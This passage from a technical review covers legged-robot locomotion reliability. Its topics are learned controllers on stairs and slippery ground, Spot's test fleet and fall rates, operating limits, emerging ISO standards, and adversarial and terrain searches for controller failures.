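The learned policy in DTC could ignore its planner's bad plans, although planners usually make robots more dependent on their maps. When Jenelten and colleagues hid a gap in a flat floor from the robot's perception, two purely model-based controllers failed in five attempts each, while DTC succeeded in all five. DTC also climbed and descended two 18 cm stairs without using its depth sensors, in three trials at up to 1.0 m/s.

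In simulation, map errors of up to 10 cm did not affect the success rate on rough ground, but larger errors steadily lowered it. On flat ground, the errors made no difference because a misplaced foot still landed on solid ground.

### Grass at the foot of a staircase

Vegetation can cause such errors where a robot needs an accurate map. *LIPM-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Stable and Perceptive Locomotion in Bipedal Robots* (Su, Luo and colleagues, 2025) describes an outdoor test in which a two-legged robot with point-like feet walked up a grassy slope to a stone staircase. Dense grass where the slope met the stairs disturbed the depth camera, and the robot stepped on the edge of a stair. It quickly adjusted its posture and climbed the remaining steps.

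The grass triggered a misplaced step but not a fall. Su and colleagues credit a reward that puts balance ahead of speed. In its basic form it is

r = r_stable + r_stable r_vel,

where r_stable measures balance and r_vel measures how closely the robot follows the commanded velocity, both on a scale from 0 to 1. An unsteady robot has an r_stable near zero, so it gains almost nothing by keeping up its speed. On simulated stairs with 20 cm steps, the policy succeeded in 80.3% of trials, compared with 41.4% without the balance reward. The outdoor recovery was a single incident, and even in simulation about one trial in five on these stairs failed.

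Simulated tests of another two-legged robot, the G1, support the view that a wrong map can be worse than none. In *Perceptive Behavior Foundation Model*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained the robot to copy recorded human movements while adapting its steps to an elevation map. It completed 94.0% of trials on slopes, boxes and stairs. The rate fell to 69.2% when the researchers set every height in the map to zero, and to 58.1% when they shuffled the correct heights into the wrong places.

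### Speed, gait and riser height

With the same policy, the highest riser the robot can manage depends strongly on the movement. Wang and colleagues ran 30 simulated trials on six-step staircases for each combination of riser height and movement.

| Riser height | Walking | Running | Cartwheel |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 cm | 100% | 87% | 87% |
| 10 cm | 100% | 73% | 90% |
| 15 cm | 100% | 30% | 43% |

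A robot rated for "15 cm stairs" on the basis of walking tests would fail most of the time if it ran. One likely reason is that the policy adapts foot positions and heights but largely keeps the timing of the original movement, which a person performed on flat ground. Wang and colleagues also demonstrated 35 types of movement on the real robot, but they did not repeat the trials, so there are no success rates from the real robot to compare with the simulated ones.

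Robots can also cope with high steps at speed by changing gait. In *Learning optimal gaits and styles for terrain-adaptive quadruped locomotion*, Bellegarda and Ijspeert (2026) trained one policy to use eleven gaits and a second to choose among them. At low speed the robot walked or trotted, but as it approached a gap or large step it switched to a bound-like gait, in which the two front legs move roughly together, as do the two hind legs. Trotting kept the body steadiest in more than half of the combinations of terrain and speed, but used the least energy in only about a quarter.

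They judged the gaits mainly by energy use, body rotation and smoothness of joint motion, so their "optimal" gait is not necessarily the least likely to cause a fall. Kang, Park and colleagues (2026) included success rate when they compared five gaits in *Agile perceptive multi-skill locomotion for quadrupedal robots in the wild*. Bounding succeeded more often at high speed and on high steps, while trotting was generally stable and efficient. Pacing, in which the legs on each side move together, often used little energy but succeeded less often than trotting.

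Kang and colleagues gave their quadruped, HOUND, a policy that switches between trotting and bounding according to the terrain, the robot's motion and the commanded speed. On a 1.1 km campus route, the robot trotted down stairs at a commanded 1 m/s and bounded over stairs at 4.3 m/s. On a 340 m forest trail, it bounded over raised logs and trotted over irregular ground. The two routes total 1.44 km, which is too short to rule out a rate of about two falls per kilometre, even if the robot never fell on either.

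In another test, HOUND jumped down three steps, each 30 cm high and 58 cm deep, and reached 6 m/s just before landing. At such speeds, a robot has little time to correct a mistake about where the edge is. In simulations by Wang and colleagues, delaying the map by 200 milliseconds lowered the success rate from 94.0% to 83.1%. A robot moving at 4.3 m/s travels 86 cm during that delay, about one and a half times the depth of the steps HOUND jumped down.

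## Industrial sites: Boston Dynamics Spot and ANYbotics ANYmal

Research trials rarely cover more than a few kilometres, but a factory inspection robot can walk the same floors every day for years. By March 2024, Spot quadrupeds had together walked more than 250,000 km, according to Boston Dynamics' *Starting on the Right Foot with Reinforcement Learning* (2024). They had worked in factories, at a nuclear plant being decommissioned and in frozen Arctic mines. Over such distances, falls too rare to show up in a research trial happen regularly enough for the manufacturer to study them.

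### Spot's hybrid controller

Before software release 4.0, Spot walked using model predictive control. In this method, the computer predicts how the robot will move over a short period, finds the best movement for that period, and begins it. It then repeats the calculation with new sensor readings.

The hard part was choosing the steps. In less than a millisecond, Spot predicted the results of dozens of different step sequences, rated them with a scoring formula, and followed the best one. According to Boston Dynamics, this method used a lot of computing power, and changing the scoring formula was risky because an adjustment that prevented one kind of fall could make others more likely.

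Boston Dynamics' example of ground that is hard to model is a customer's inspection route where Spot has to step over the edge of a liquid-containment vessel. The floor there may be wet or greasy, so the robot can slip as well as trip. A high, slow swing helps a foot clear the edge, but a slip calls for a quick step to catch the body, so a single formula has to balance the two. The Robot Report's *Spot 2.0 launches with improved autonomy, mobility* notes that the industrial sites where Spot works often have concrete floors that are slippery with dust.

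Release 4.0 combined model predictive control with a learned policy. The policy handles the part of the strategy that engineers had found hard to program. This is evidently the choice of steps, because Spot no longer has to run many predictive controllers side by side. The model-based controller still turns the chosen strategy into balanced motion, which it already did well.

The learned part of Spot's controller therefore has a narrower role than either the ANYmal policies, which adjust each leg's motion directly, or the research policy by Miller and colleagues, which made Spot run more than three times as fast as its standard controller allows.

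The model's assumptions limit the whole hybrid system. One assumption is that the legs move in a regular, repeating pattern. With an experimental controller that did not assume this, Spot climbed boxes more than 70 cm high, over twice its official step limit of 30 cm.

### A test fleet that walks day and night

Boston Dynamics trained the policy in more than a million simulations, with random stair dimensions, roughness and friction. The reward function favoured following navigation commands without falling or bumping the body into things. Engineers then tested the policy in simulated scenarios of increasing difficulty. In one kind of test, they lowered the friction coefficient step by step to find the most slippery floor the robot could cross reliably. The policy had to improve on the old controller in certain scenarios and do no worse in hundreds of others.

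A policy that met these standards moved on to real robots. Boston Dynamics keeps a fleet of Spots walking day and night, for a combined total of more than 2,000 hours a week, on indoor and outdoor ground, various stairs and floor materials, and in simulated weather. That total would require at least twelve robots running nonstop. In one hour, twelve robots would accumulate almost seven times the combined operating time of the four ANYmals in the prize round of the Subterranean Challenge.

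That much walking is enough to measure a fairly low fall rate. Suppose the old controller falls once every 300 hours and a new one once every 600. In one week, the fleet would have about seven falls with the old controller and three with the new one, a difference that could easily be chance. After five weeks with each, the counts would be about 33 and 17. Two equally good controllers would differ that much only about 3% of the time.

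Rare surfaces take much longer to test. If the fleet spends 1% of its time on oily floors, it collects 20 hours on oil each week. Even if no robot fell on oil that week, the true rate could still be one fall every seven hours on oil. The problem would barely show in the fleet-wide average, but a customer whose route is mostly oily would notice it quickly.

### Falls that a simulator cannot reproduce

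When a robot falls or has other trouble moving, and the event is "reproducible within a physics simulation", engineers recreate it and add it to either the training or the evaluation scenarios. Boston Dynamics acknowledges that retraining in this way protects the robot against kinds of failure that have already occurred.

Requiring that a fall be reproducible in simulation excludes any fall whose cause the simulator does not model. Simulators often do not model yielding ground or tangled vegetation, and a bar that bends under a foot or a loose cable around a leg could be just as hard to recreate. Engineers can add such effects one at a time, but only after working out what caused the fall.

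A fall can also be hard to reproduce in simulation. Spot's log may show that a foot slid, but it cannot contain a friction measurement from before the slip, so engineers have to try friction values until the simulated robot falls in a similar way. Several explanations may fit, because a fall caused by a small patch of grease under one foot, for example, might look much like a fall on a floor that is moderately slippery throughout. If the engineers choose the wrong explanation, they train the policy for a hazard that did not cause the fall.

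The selection also changes which falls remain. Suppose that engineers can reproduce 80 of every 100 falls in simulation, and that retraining prevents 90% of those 80. The total drops from 100 to 28, but the simulator cannot reproduce 20 of the remaining 28, or 71%, compared with 20% before. Each further round of retraining can prevent fewer falls, and the simulated tests increasingly overstate how safe the robot is.

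The real test fleet partly compensates for this. If an update caused more unexplained falls, the fleet's total number of falls would still rise. Training can also help with conditions the simulator lacks, as the blind ANYmal's walks through mud showed. But the fleet cannot reveal a hazard that exists only at a customer's site. For such hazards, the company depends on data from customers' robots, which Boston Dynamics' *FAQ* lists alongside the test fleet as a source for finding performance gaps.

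### How often Spot falls

Boston Dynamics puts the old controller's mean time between falls at "hundreds of hours". For the hybrid controller, it reports only that Spot is less likely to fall, even on extremely slick or irregular surfaces. It gives no new rate, no figures for individual surfaces and no count of slips that did not end in a fall.

GretAi's *Boston Dynamics Releases Updated Spot Variant for Research Purposes* (2024) reports that Spot falls once every 50 km on average. It is a repost of a news article about a talk by Aaron Saunders, Boston Dynamics' chief technology officer. The article presents the figure as a sign of how much Spot has improved, but does not identify the software version or define a fall.

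The two figures are hard to reconcile. At Spot's top speed of 1.6 m/s, walking 50 km takes about 9 hours. If 50 km took 200 hours, the robot's average speed would be 0.25 km/h, less than a twentieth of its top speed. The 200 hours may include a lot of standing, or the figures may come from different robots or controllers. A site operator should therefore not use the hourly figure to predict falls per hour of walking.

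At a rate of one fall per 50 km, a robot that walks 1 km a day would fall about seven times a year. All the Spots in use at the time together walked nearly the circumference of the Earth every three months, which at that rate means about 800 falls a quarter, or nearly nine a day.

This fall rate does not show that Spot is safer than ANYmal, because the four ANYmals' 1.7 km without a fall is compatible with both the same rate and one 85 times as high. The comparison would be fairer if both robots had walked similar ground, since customers may well remove the worst hazards when they prepare a route for Spot.

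### Floor grates and the evidence from ANYmal

Kurtz's *Enhancing Spot's stability on challenging terrain* gives the perspective of Osedea, a company that adapts Spot for industrial clients. One client had linear floor grates running across the robot's path. Spot occasionally steps into holes slightly larger than its foot, so a foot could drop between two bars, and it could get stuck if a bar bent. The passage was too narrow for the robot to walk around the grates, and a stumble could damage sensitive equipment nearby.

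Osedea fitted bumpers to the sides of each foot, slightly above the sole. They touch nothing on a normal floor. When a foot starts to drop into a gap, the bumpers catch on the edges and the robot can adjust its next movement. In initial tests, they seemed to reduce the risk of tripping or getting stuck, though Kurtz does not give the number of trials. The bumpers required no retraining, and they would work even if a simulator could not reproduce a bending bar.

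The width of the gaps matters more here than whether the surface is called a grating. A foot cannot drop into a mesh with openings smaller than itself, but such a mesh can still mislead the sensors, as happened when the Deep Robotics X30 stalled at a steel-grating staircase.

Learned ANYmal controllers have also handled features of industrial buildings in contests and research trials, including steep stairs, a reflective metal floor and a slippery platform. But these tests lasted only a few hours in total, so they don't show how often a robot would fall if it inspected wet ramps or oily gratings every day. They also used research versions of the software, which may differ from the versions industrial customers receive.

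### Surface limits for customers

Manufacturers reduce the risk of falls partly by telling customers where not to use a robot. Boston Dynamics' product page, *Spot*, gives a maximum slope of 30° and a maximum step height of 30 cm. Emesent, which makes a mapping sensor for Spot, adds a list of surfaces in its guide *Limitations & Safety*, drawing on Boston Dynamics' documentation for autonomous routes. InDro Robotics, a distributor, gives limits for the Unitree B2-W, a quadruped with wheels on its legs, in its *Safety Instructions*.

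The ANYmal column in the table shows what the robot did in the trials described earlier. A manufacturer would normally set operating limits below these demonstrated abilities to leave a margin.

| | Spot, limits for users | Unitree B2-W, limits for users | ANYmal, research trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slope | Up to 30° | Less than 20° | Climbed a mountain path of up to 20.8° |
| Step height | Up to 30 cm | Less than 20 cm | Reliably crossed steps of up to 30.5 cm |
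| Ice | Avoid | Do not use | Recovered from slips on frozen ground with a model-based controller |
| Wet or smooth floors | Avoid slippery surfaces | Move gently and smoothly on glass or tile | Kept walking on a wet whiteboard with a learned controller |

Boston Dynamics' *About Spot* specifies stairs that meet US building codes, typically with a rise of 7 inches (17.8 cm) and a run of 10 to 11 inches (25 to 28 cm). Their overall slope of about 32° to 35° exceeds the 30° slope limit, but each tread is level, so the feet need less friction than on a ramp of the same angle. The 45° staircase that ANYmal descended in the Urban Circuit would be too steep for this specification.

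Emesent also advises against using Spot on stairways with open sides or with people below, and on raised platforms without barriers. It says people should stay at least 2 m from the robot. The guide lists rebar mesh, netting and ladders lying on their side as hazards that can trap a foot. Its general list of places to avoid includes grass, but it also lists grass as an acceptable surface unless it is wet.

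Some terrain limits have little to do with balance. InDro Robotics' instructions for another legged robot rule out gravel because the robot is not dustproof, and wet ground because it is not waterproof, so a ban on gravel in a manual is not always evidence that the robot would fall on it.

These limits also show how far current products are from the best research results. Robots with learned controllers have crossed snow, oil and loose stones in trials, but customers are told to avoid ice or slippery floors. Products need to be more reliable, because a 90% success rate is a good research result but would mean frequent falls on a daily inspection route.

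### Leaving the design domain without noticing

Together, such limits define an operational design domain. A robot can check some of them using its own sensors. Its inertial unit measures the slope it is standing on, and its cameras can estimate step height. If a ramp is too steep, the software can stop the robot. But no sensor gives it a comparable measurement of friction before a foot slides.

Spot can leave its design domain on a slope well below its stated limit. Suppose it comes to a 10° ramp, a third of that limit, with a thin film of oil on it. Standing still on 10° requires a friction coefficient of at least 0.18, and the oil might leave only 0.15, the value for the more slippery wet tiles mentioned earlier. The robot would then be outside its domain as soon as it put its weight on the ramp, but the first evidence would be the slip. Stopping wouldn't help, because the robot would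 slide even when standing still.

The 30° limit has the same problem on a larger scale. Just standing on a 30° slope requires a friction coefficient of at least 0.58, the same as the value for the less slippery series of wet tiles, so Spot would have no margin when climbing a ramp of those tiles at that angle.

"Slippery" is also too vague for a person to check. None of the limits above includes a friction coefficient, so a site manager who measures a floor's friction would not know which readings to accept. Boston Dynamics looks for such a threshold in its simulated tests. A published value, with a safety margin and a test method, would let customers measure their floors before they approve a route.

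Even then, one measurement would not be enough, because floor conditions change. Emesent allows operation in light rain but not on slippery surfaces, so a shower can make a smooth floor slippery enough to fall outside the design domain while the robot is crossing it. Leaks and condensation can do the same indoors. A robot that repeats a route could record where its feet slip and alert staff when a floor is becoming more slippery, but this would not protect it from a fresh spill.

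The people who run the site are responsible for finding such spills. Boston Dynamics' *Spot Arm Safety and Operations Manual* (2025), which covers Spot robots fitted with the company's robotic arm, requires customers to carry out their own risk assessment before use. The assessment has to consider walking surfaces, slopes, stairways, lighting and condensation. The manual's list of factors that can make the robot lose its balance includes lubricants and other slippery materials that site management has not detected and dealt with. In the terms of ISO 21448, the customer is responsible for removing a triggering condition that the robot cannot detect.

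### Safety stops that can cause a fall

An emergency stop can make a legged robot fall. On a Spot with an arm, a safety stop cuts power to the motors without locking the legs or arm. On flat ground, the body sinks and the arm collapses. On stairs or a slope, the robot may tip over or slide downhill. Boston Dynamics leaves the joints unlocked because a robot frozen in a random posture would probably be unbalanced, and stiff limbs could hit things harder as it fell.

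Spot's stop can take up to 200 milliseconds to respond. At its top speed of 1.6 m/s, the robot covers 32 cm in that time, more than the depth of a stair tread. Operators must allow at least 1.2 m in front of and behind the robot and 2 m on each side, because the arm can swing out in any direction.

This is one reason to keep people off the stairs below the robot. A worker who meets it on a staircase and presses the emergency stop could make it fall on them. Boston Dynamics also warns people not to grab a robot that appears to be losing its balance. A falling Spot is dangerous because it weighs about 33 kg, even without the arm. The company's *Guidelines for Robust Payload Design* says that crashes onto hard surfaces can produce shocks of up to 180 times the acceleration of gravity.

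In an early edition of the *Spot User Guide*, Boston Dynamics warned that losing the wireless connection could also make Spot fall. The robot would sit after 3 seconds without a connection and switch off its motors after 8, and on stairs or a slope it could slide or fall as it tried to sit. The guide also warned that Spot could not detect cliff edges and might walk off them, so customers had to block edges with guardrails or netting. Later software has improved Spot's detection of drops, but Kurtz's account shows that it can still miss a gap.

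### Standards for robots that balance

ISO is drafting a safety standard, ISO 25785-1, for industrial mobile robots with "actively controlled stability", meaning robots that need active control to stay balanced and could become unstable without power. Safety rules for industrial machines often assume that a machine without power is stable. The new standard covers quadrupeds, two-legged robots and robots that balance on wheels, in workplaces that exclude the public or restrict its access.

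The standard is not yet in force. ISO registered a stage of the working draft in June 2025, and by June 2026 it had begun consulting on a committee draft, which still faces later drafts and votes. A European version has been in preparation since 9 January 2026, according to *Safety requirements for industrial mobile robots with actively controlled stability*, a project record from DIN, the German standards body. A parallel ISO draft for other industrial mobile robots excludes those that need active balancing, so it will not be a substitute in the meantime.

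The draft also omits many of the places where quadrupeds work, because it does not cover the hazards of underground use, potentially explosive atmospheres, nuclear environments or extreme climates. An inspection robot in a mine or on a gas platform would therefore need further safety measures even if it met the whole standard. The draft also excludes robots whose speed and direction only an operator controls. ISO plans a second part on integrating robots into a particular application, which would have to cover floors, ramps and stairs together.

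ISO 18646-5, a different standard that covers the walking performance of legged service robots, has been available since July 2026 (ISO, 2026). It includes tests on stairs, slopes and obstacles, according to *中国牵头制定！全球首个腿式机器人国际标准发布*, a report for China's state broadcaster (李, 2026). Common tests could make manufacturers' claims easier to compare.

However, a good result in these tests does not prove that a robot is safe. ISO states in the scope that the standard is not intended for verifying or validating safety requirements. Whoever evaluates the robot also chooses the tests, so two robots tested under the same standard may have faced different conditions.

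European machinery law places some of the responsibility on the customer. Boston Dynamics' *Spot Terms and Conditions of Lease* (2023) classes the Spot Arm as partly completed machinery under the EU's 2006 Machinery Directive. The arm's manual therefore includes a declaration of incorporation and requires a separate risk assessment for the finished application. Whoever deploys the robot must then decide whether a particular floor is safe for it, without a published friction limit to refer to.

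## Computer search for failures in a controller that had not fallen in the field

A computer search looks for rare falls by trying to cause them, whereas a test fleet walks until they happen. A team at ETH Zurich ran such a search on the perceptive ANYmal policy by Miki and colleagues, which had completed a mountain hike and the prize round of the Subterranean Challenge without a fall. The team included Miki, Lee and Hutter, who had helped develop the policy. *Rethinking Robustness Assessment* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) reports that the search made the robot lose its balance even on flat ground.

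### A second policy trained to cause failures

Shi and colleagues left the walking policy unchanged and used reinforcement learning to train a second network, the adversary. Fifty times a second, the adversary receives the same readings as the walking policy and chooses a set of small disturbances. Because it reacts to the robot's state, it can time a disturbance for the moment when the robot is least able to absorb it, which random noise does only by chance.

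A large enough disturbance would knock over any robot, so Shi and colleagues set limits based on experience with robots in the field.

| Disturbance | Limit in each direction | What it represents |
|---|---|---|
| Commanded speed, forwards and sideways | 0.5 m/s | Bad commands from a person or navigation program |
| Commanded rate of turn | 0.5 radians per second | The same |
| Error in estimated roll, pitch and yaw | 3° | Mistakes by the robot's state estimator |
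| Force on the feet | 15 N | Stumbling and slipping |

Each disturbance could change by at most a tenth of its limit per time step, so it took at least 0.2 seconds to go from zero to that limit.

Training the adversary maximises

E[Σ γᵗ (−1_alive + r_aux)] − λ Π_i ‖θ_i‖_∞.

E is the average over many runs, and γ is the discount on later time steps. The term 1_alive equals 1 until the robot fails, so the adversary loses a point for each step before then. A failure is a fall or a collision of the robot's body.

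Falls are rare at first, so the adversary also earns a smaller reward for making the robot unsteady:

r_aux = c_orient g_z + c_shake (ω_x² + ω_y²) + c_torque Σ_j max(|τ_j|/τ_lim,j − 1, 0).

Here g_z is the vertical component of the gravity direction, measured in the robot's body frame. It is −1 when the robot stands upright and rises as the robot tips over. The body rolls at rate ω_x and pitches at rate ω_y. Joint j has torque τ_j and torque limit τ_lim,j. The three constants c set the weight of each term.

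The last term of the objective keeps the disturbances smooth. In this term, θ_i is the weights in layer i of the adversary's network, ‖θ_i‖_∞ measures their size, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The product over all layers is an upper bound on the network's Lipschitz constant, the most its output can change per unit change in input. Without this penalty, the adversary's output switched abruptly between the largest positive and negative values, which real sensor errors seldom do.

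Training the adversary on a simpler objective, the negative of the walking policy's reward, did not work. A fall ends the penalties for walking badly, so the adversary learned to make the robot walk badly instead of fall.

### How the disturbances relate to terrain

An orientation error of 3° makes level ground seem like a 5% slope. If the robot leaned by 3° to compensate, a centre of mass half a metre above the ground would move about 2.6 cm. Such errors grow on uneven or slippery ground.

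The adversary's foot forces are only large enough to represent mild slips and stumbles. For example, a 50 kg robot trotting on two feet carries 245 N on each, and one foot might push sideways with 60 N. If that foot lands on a patch with a friction coefficient of 0.1, the ground can supply only about 25 N of sideways force. This loss of about 35 N is more than twice the adversary's limit.

The adversary could not alter the elevation map, so the search left out false floors and hidden drops. Shi and colleagues acknowledged that the map's 208 height readings were probably vulnerable too, but they doubted that their method could handle so many values.

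### Random pushes and learned attacks

Shi and colleagues first tried the method on a much simpler blind policy, which received no past readings. The simulated robot walked on flat ground at 0.4 m/s, and the adversary could push its body with up to 100 N along each horizontal axis. For comparison, they ran four standard tests with the same force limit: a constant push, a random push that changed every two seconds, a maximum push in a random direction every two seconds, and a brief impact.

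The standard tests caused no failures in 1,000 trials, so the failure rate under random pushes is probably below 0.3%. But the learned adversary made the same controller fail every time. A low failure rate under random pushes is weak evidence of how the controller handles a push with the worst possible timing.

People were not much better than random pushes at making the robot fall. Shi and colleagues gave 100 volunteers with a background in robotics five minutes each to try, by pushing the robot and overriding its commands. Only three succeeded, and the quickest of them took 4.0 seconds on average. A computer adversary with similar limits on information and reaction speed took 1.38 seconds.

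### Failures of the field-tested policy

The robot running the policy by Miki and colleagues fell under any two of three disturbances (foot forces, orientation errors and bad commands), but not under any one alone. Mild slipping was therefore dangerous to this policy only in combination with another disturbance. Real slips often involve a second disturbance because they also cause errors in the state estimate.

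When the robot was near a staircase in simulation, the adversary first turned it towards the edge of the stairs and then used the stairs to make it fall. On flat ground, the adversary attacked immediately.

Shi and colleagues then repeated an attack on a real ANYmal on flat ground. They used only commands and orientation errors because they could not accurately reproduce the simulated foot forces on hardware. With orientation errors of up to 3°, the robot lost its balance, and the test was stopped before it could damage itself. With the errors scaled down to a maximum of 2°, it kept walking. The simulated robot also failed at the 3° limit but not at the 2° limit.

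This agreement is good evidence that the weakness is real, although Shi and colleagues do not report how many times they repeated the test. The evidence for the foot forces, the part of the attack closest to slipping and stumbling, comes only from simulation.

### Retraining and attacking again

To repair the weakness, Shi and colleagues continued training the walking policy with all three kinds of disturbance. The simulated robots faced the learned adversary 5% of the time and random disturbances otherwise, because too many attacks would have made the policy overcautious. They then trained a new adversary against the repaired policy, but it could not make the robot fall in simulation or on the real robot, even with orientation errors of up to 5°.

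In ordinary walking on four kinds of terrain, the repair changed the average error in following the commanded speed by less than 0.01 m/s. The team also disturbed the robot on a wet whiteboard and a soft mattress, surfaces that were not part of the attack. The original policy quickly lost its balance on both, while the repaired one recovered. These were demonstrations without a count of trials, but they suggest that small forces on the feet can prepare a policy for some real slips.

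A controller may still have weaknesses after a second attack fails. Shi and colleagues showed this with a simple policy trained only on pushes from roughly in front or behind. The first adversary made the robot fall by pushing it to the left. After retraining, the robot resisted those pushes, but a second adversary made it fall by pushing it to the right. Each adversary tends to converge on one method of attack, and repeated searches are not guaranteed to find every weakness.

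### From one failure to a failure rate

One objection is that a sequence of disturbances may almost never occur, even if each disturbance in it is realistic. In response, Shi and colleagues point to their limits on the disturbances' size and rate of change, and to a recording of the robot's real orientation errors, which peaked at almost 3° on a flat indoor floor. They conclude that the risk of such failures in operation is "non-negligible".

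The recording shows that errors of that size occur, but not that they coincide with commands that would cause a fall at that moment. Suppose a fall requires three commands and three orientation errors each to have a particular sign in five successive 0.2-second intervals. If each sign were random and independent, the chance would be 1 in 2³⁰, or about one in a billion. A robot that walked without stopping would meet such a sequence about once every seven years.

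Real disturbances, however, are not independent. Within a second, one slip can push the body, upset the orientation estimate and make a navigation program change its command. The true rate could therefore be far higher than the calculated rate, and the attack does not show by how much.

A successful attack therefore disproves the claim that a policy never falls within the stated limits, and makes an unknown hazard a known one. A failure rate requires a further ingredient, the probability P(x) of meeting each set of conditions x in actual use. With that, a search can still concentrate on dangerous conditions and correct for doing so. This is importance sampling:

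p = E_Q[1_fail(x) P(x)/Q(x)],

where p is the failure rate, 1_fail is 1 if the robot fails and 0 otherwise, and Q(x) is the probability with which the search tries x. A failure that the search tries a thousand times more often than it occurs in use counts for a thousandth.

The alternative is to draw conditions at random from P, but this takes a number of runs proportional to 1/p, as *Geometry-informed importance sampling for rare events* (2026) notes. Another method, subset simulation, splits a rare failure into more common stages. *SCARCE* (2026) gives the formula

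P(failure) = P(F₁) P(F₂ | F₁) … P(F_L | F_{L−1}),

where each event F includes the next and the last is the failure itself. For a walking robot, the stages could be increasing angles of tilt. If each stage has a probability of about 0.1 given the one before, six stages reach a failure rate of one in a million. With 1,000 simulated runs per stage, the estimate would have a relative error of about 23% at best. Random sampling would need about 19 million runs for the same accuracy.

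Neither paper is about robots, and neither method can supply P. Someone would first have to measure how often a site's floors are wet and how the robot's errors vary together when a foot slips.

### Searching over terrain

Shi and colleagues disturbed the robot without changing the ground. In *Generating Diverse Challenging Terrains for Legged Robots Using Quality-Diversity Algorithm* (2025), Esquerre-Pourtère, Kim and Park searched for difficult ground. They built each simulated terrain from eight smooth or flat-topped bumps and hollows, described by 64 numbers in all. They tested the robot 20 times on each terrain, from slightly different starting positions, and gave it 20 seconds to cross each time.

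A terrain scored well if it caused large penalties p_j, for faults such as stumbling or straying from the commanded direction, and caused them consistently:

f = Σ_j mean(p_j) − Σ_j std(p_j).

Another term favoured terrains on which the robot's body hit the ground every time. The algorithm sorted terrains by the mixture of penalties they caused and kept the highest-scoring one for each mixture, so it collected different kinds of failure.

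The search produced 1,129 terrains for a simulated ANYmal. On one, the robot walked along a ridge with two diagonally opposite legs straddling it and kept hitting a hind shank. On another, it got stuck against an obstacle. The two-legged Cassie consistently veered to one side on a raised strip, but only when the strip was a particular width. A test on a few hand-built courses could easily have missed this problem.

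Esquerre-Pourtère and colleagues then trained the ANYmal policy further on three mixtures of terrain. The table shows the percentage of runs in which the robot's body did not collide with anything.

| Test terrain | Trained on hand-made terrain | Half hand-made, half random | Half hand-made, half from the search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-made | 97.1 | 97.6 | 98.0 |
| Difficult random | 86.5 | 95.4 | 97.6 |
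| From the search, not used in training | 59.8 | 87.6 | 91.4 |

Most of the improvement came from adding difficult random terrain, and the search added a few more points. A robot that got stuck without its body hitting anything also counted as a success, so the table gives little information about stalls. The search did not vary friction or stiffness, and some of its terrains may be unrealistic or impossible to cross.

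An adversary can also falsify the robot's terrain map instead of changing the ground, an approach Shi and colleagues had left for later work. In *Learning Robust Motion Skills via Critical Adversarial Attacks for Humanoid Robots*, Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2025) scaled and shifted the map's heights together to avoid having to choose each one separately. Their adversary attacked a Unitree G1 and could also disturb its body readings, joint targets and motor strength. It was penalized for each time step in which it acted, which discouraged constant attacks. In one simulated run, it did nothing while the robot was on flat ground and attacked as the robot was about to climb a staircase.

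In simulation, a policy trained with ordinary randomization succeeded in 94.4% of runs under random disturbances and in none under attack by the adversary. After training against the adversary, it succeeded in 95.7% of runs under attack. Zhang and colleagues also tested both versions on real ground, with 20 trials on each surface.

| Surface | Ordinary randomization | Trained against the adversary |
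|---|---|---|
| Slopes | 55% | 90% |
| Stairs | 45% | 85% |
| Gravel | 70% | 90% |
| Sand | 70% | 90% |
| Grass | 80% | 95% |

Across all five surfaces, failures dropped from 36 to 10 per 100 trials. This is the best evidence so far that failures found by an adversary matter on real terrain. The ordinary policy often tripped on thin ridges where two kinds of ground met, and these ridges barely showed up in its map. The G1 has two legs, so a quadruped might gain less.

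### Building new terrain from located failures

Newer methods use a policy's failures to choose what it trains on next. *High-speed control and navigation for quadrupedal robots on complex and discrete terrain* (2025) trains a walking policy in competition with a network that learns where to place stepping stones. The stones become harder to cross whenever the policy does well enough.

*FCTS* (Parameswaran, Kim and colleagues, 2026) uses a large language model to write new terrain. The software runs a policy 512 times on each test terrain and finds the place where the policy most often stops. The language model receives the location and cause of the failure, the robot's posture and a map of the surrounding ground. It then writes one terrain that reproduces the difficulty, one that varies it and one that combines the two. The next round of training is split evenly between these terrains and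 older ones, so that the policy keeps its existing skills.

Some new terrains don't lead to useful results, so a tree search selects which of the policies trained so far to develop further. It favours those that have led to good results and those it has tried least. The search completed about 25 rounds of training in 24 hours.

Parameswaran and colleagues tested the results in simulation on ground scanned from a real debris site, which the search had not used. The table shows the percentage of runs that reached the end of the course.

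| Course | Best of three other methods | FCTS |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 31.5 | 84.0 |
| Medium | 28.4 | 85.8 |
| Hard | 14.9 | 44.7 |
| Very hard | 0.8 | 11.4 |

On a second site, with exposed beams and large gaps, FCTS did better than the other methods on one route (27.7% against 23.8%) and worse on the other (10.2% against 25.0%). The comparison also gives FCTS an advantage, because its procedure picks whichever of its policies does best on the scanned site. A Spot robot running one of the policies crossed a real pallet, a raised block and a descending staircase, but the debris-site results come only from simulation.

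ANYbotics has tried a related method on its production software. In *Predictive Safety Curricula for Robust Legged Locomotion*, Ovinnikov, Sutter and colleagues (2026) trained a network to predict how much trouble a simulated robot would have, counting excessive tilt, legs folded too close to the body, and knocks to the thighs and shanks. Training then returned more often to the terrain and random events for which the network predicted the most trouble. The walking policy's reward stayed the same.

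On simulated terrain weighted towards difficult ground, the new policy had a failure rate of 4.8%, compared with 6.2% for the best alternative. The difference was smaller than the typical variation between training runs, but the hardware results were clearer. In 50 trips up and down a staircase, the standard policy knocked a shank on 33 trips and the new policy on none. With only 50 trips, the new policy's true rate could be as high as about 6%.

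In a separate test, the robot crossed a step 25 cm high 300 times with each method. With the new method, 11 of every 100 crossings involved a shank collision, compared with 29 for the method that had been the best alternative in the simulated tests. But foot scrapes against the step rose from 14 to 29 per 100 crossings. The predictor did not count foot scrapes as trouble, so nothing steered training toward the conditions that caused them.

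### Predicting failures while the robot walks

ANYbotics discards its predictor after training, but a similar network could raise alarms while a robot is operating. In simulation, about 69% of the moments followed by a body collision within two seconds were among the 10% that the predictor rated most dangerous. But body collisions are rare, so most alarms would still be false, and a robot that stopped at each one would stall constantly.

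Other predictors use the shape of the ground ahead. *VOCALoco* (Wu, Danesh and colleagues, 2025) gave an ANYmal robot separate policies for walking, climbing stairs and descending stairs. For each policy, a network uses a height map to predict the chance that the robot will cover the next 1.5 m in four seconds without a body collision. The software rejects policies whose chance is too low and, from the rest, picks the one expected to use the least energy.

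The predictor's weak point is ground that the cameras cannot see. To keep it from being too cautious near the top of a staircase, Wu and colleagues fill each missing height with the last known height behind it. A hidden drop would then appear as level ground, so the predictor could rate a step over an edge as safe.

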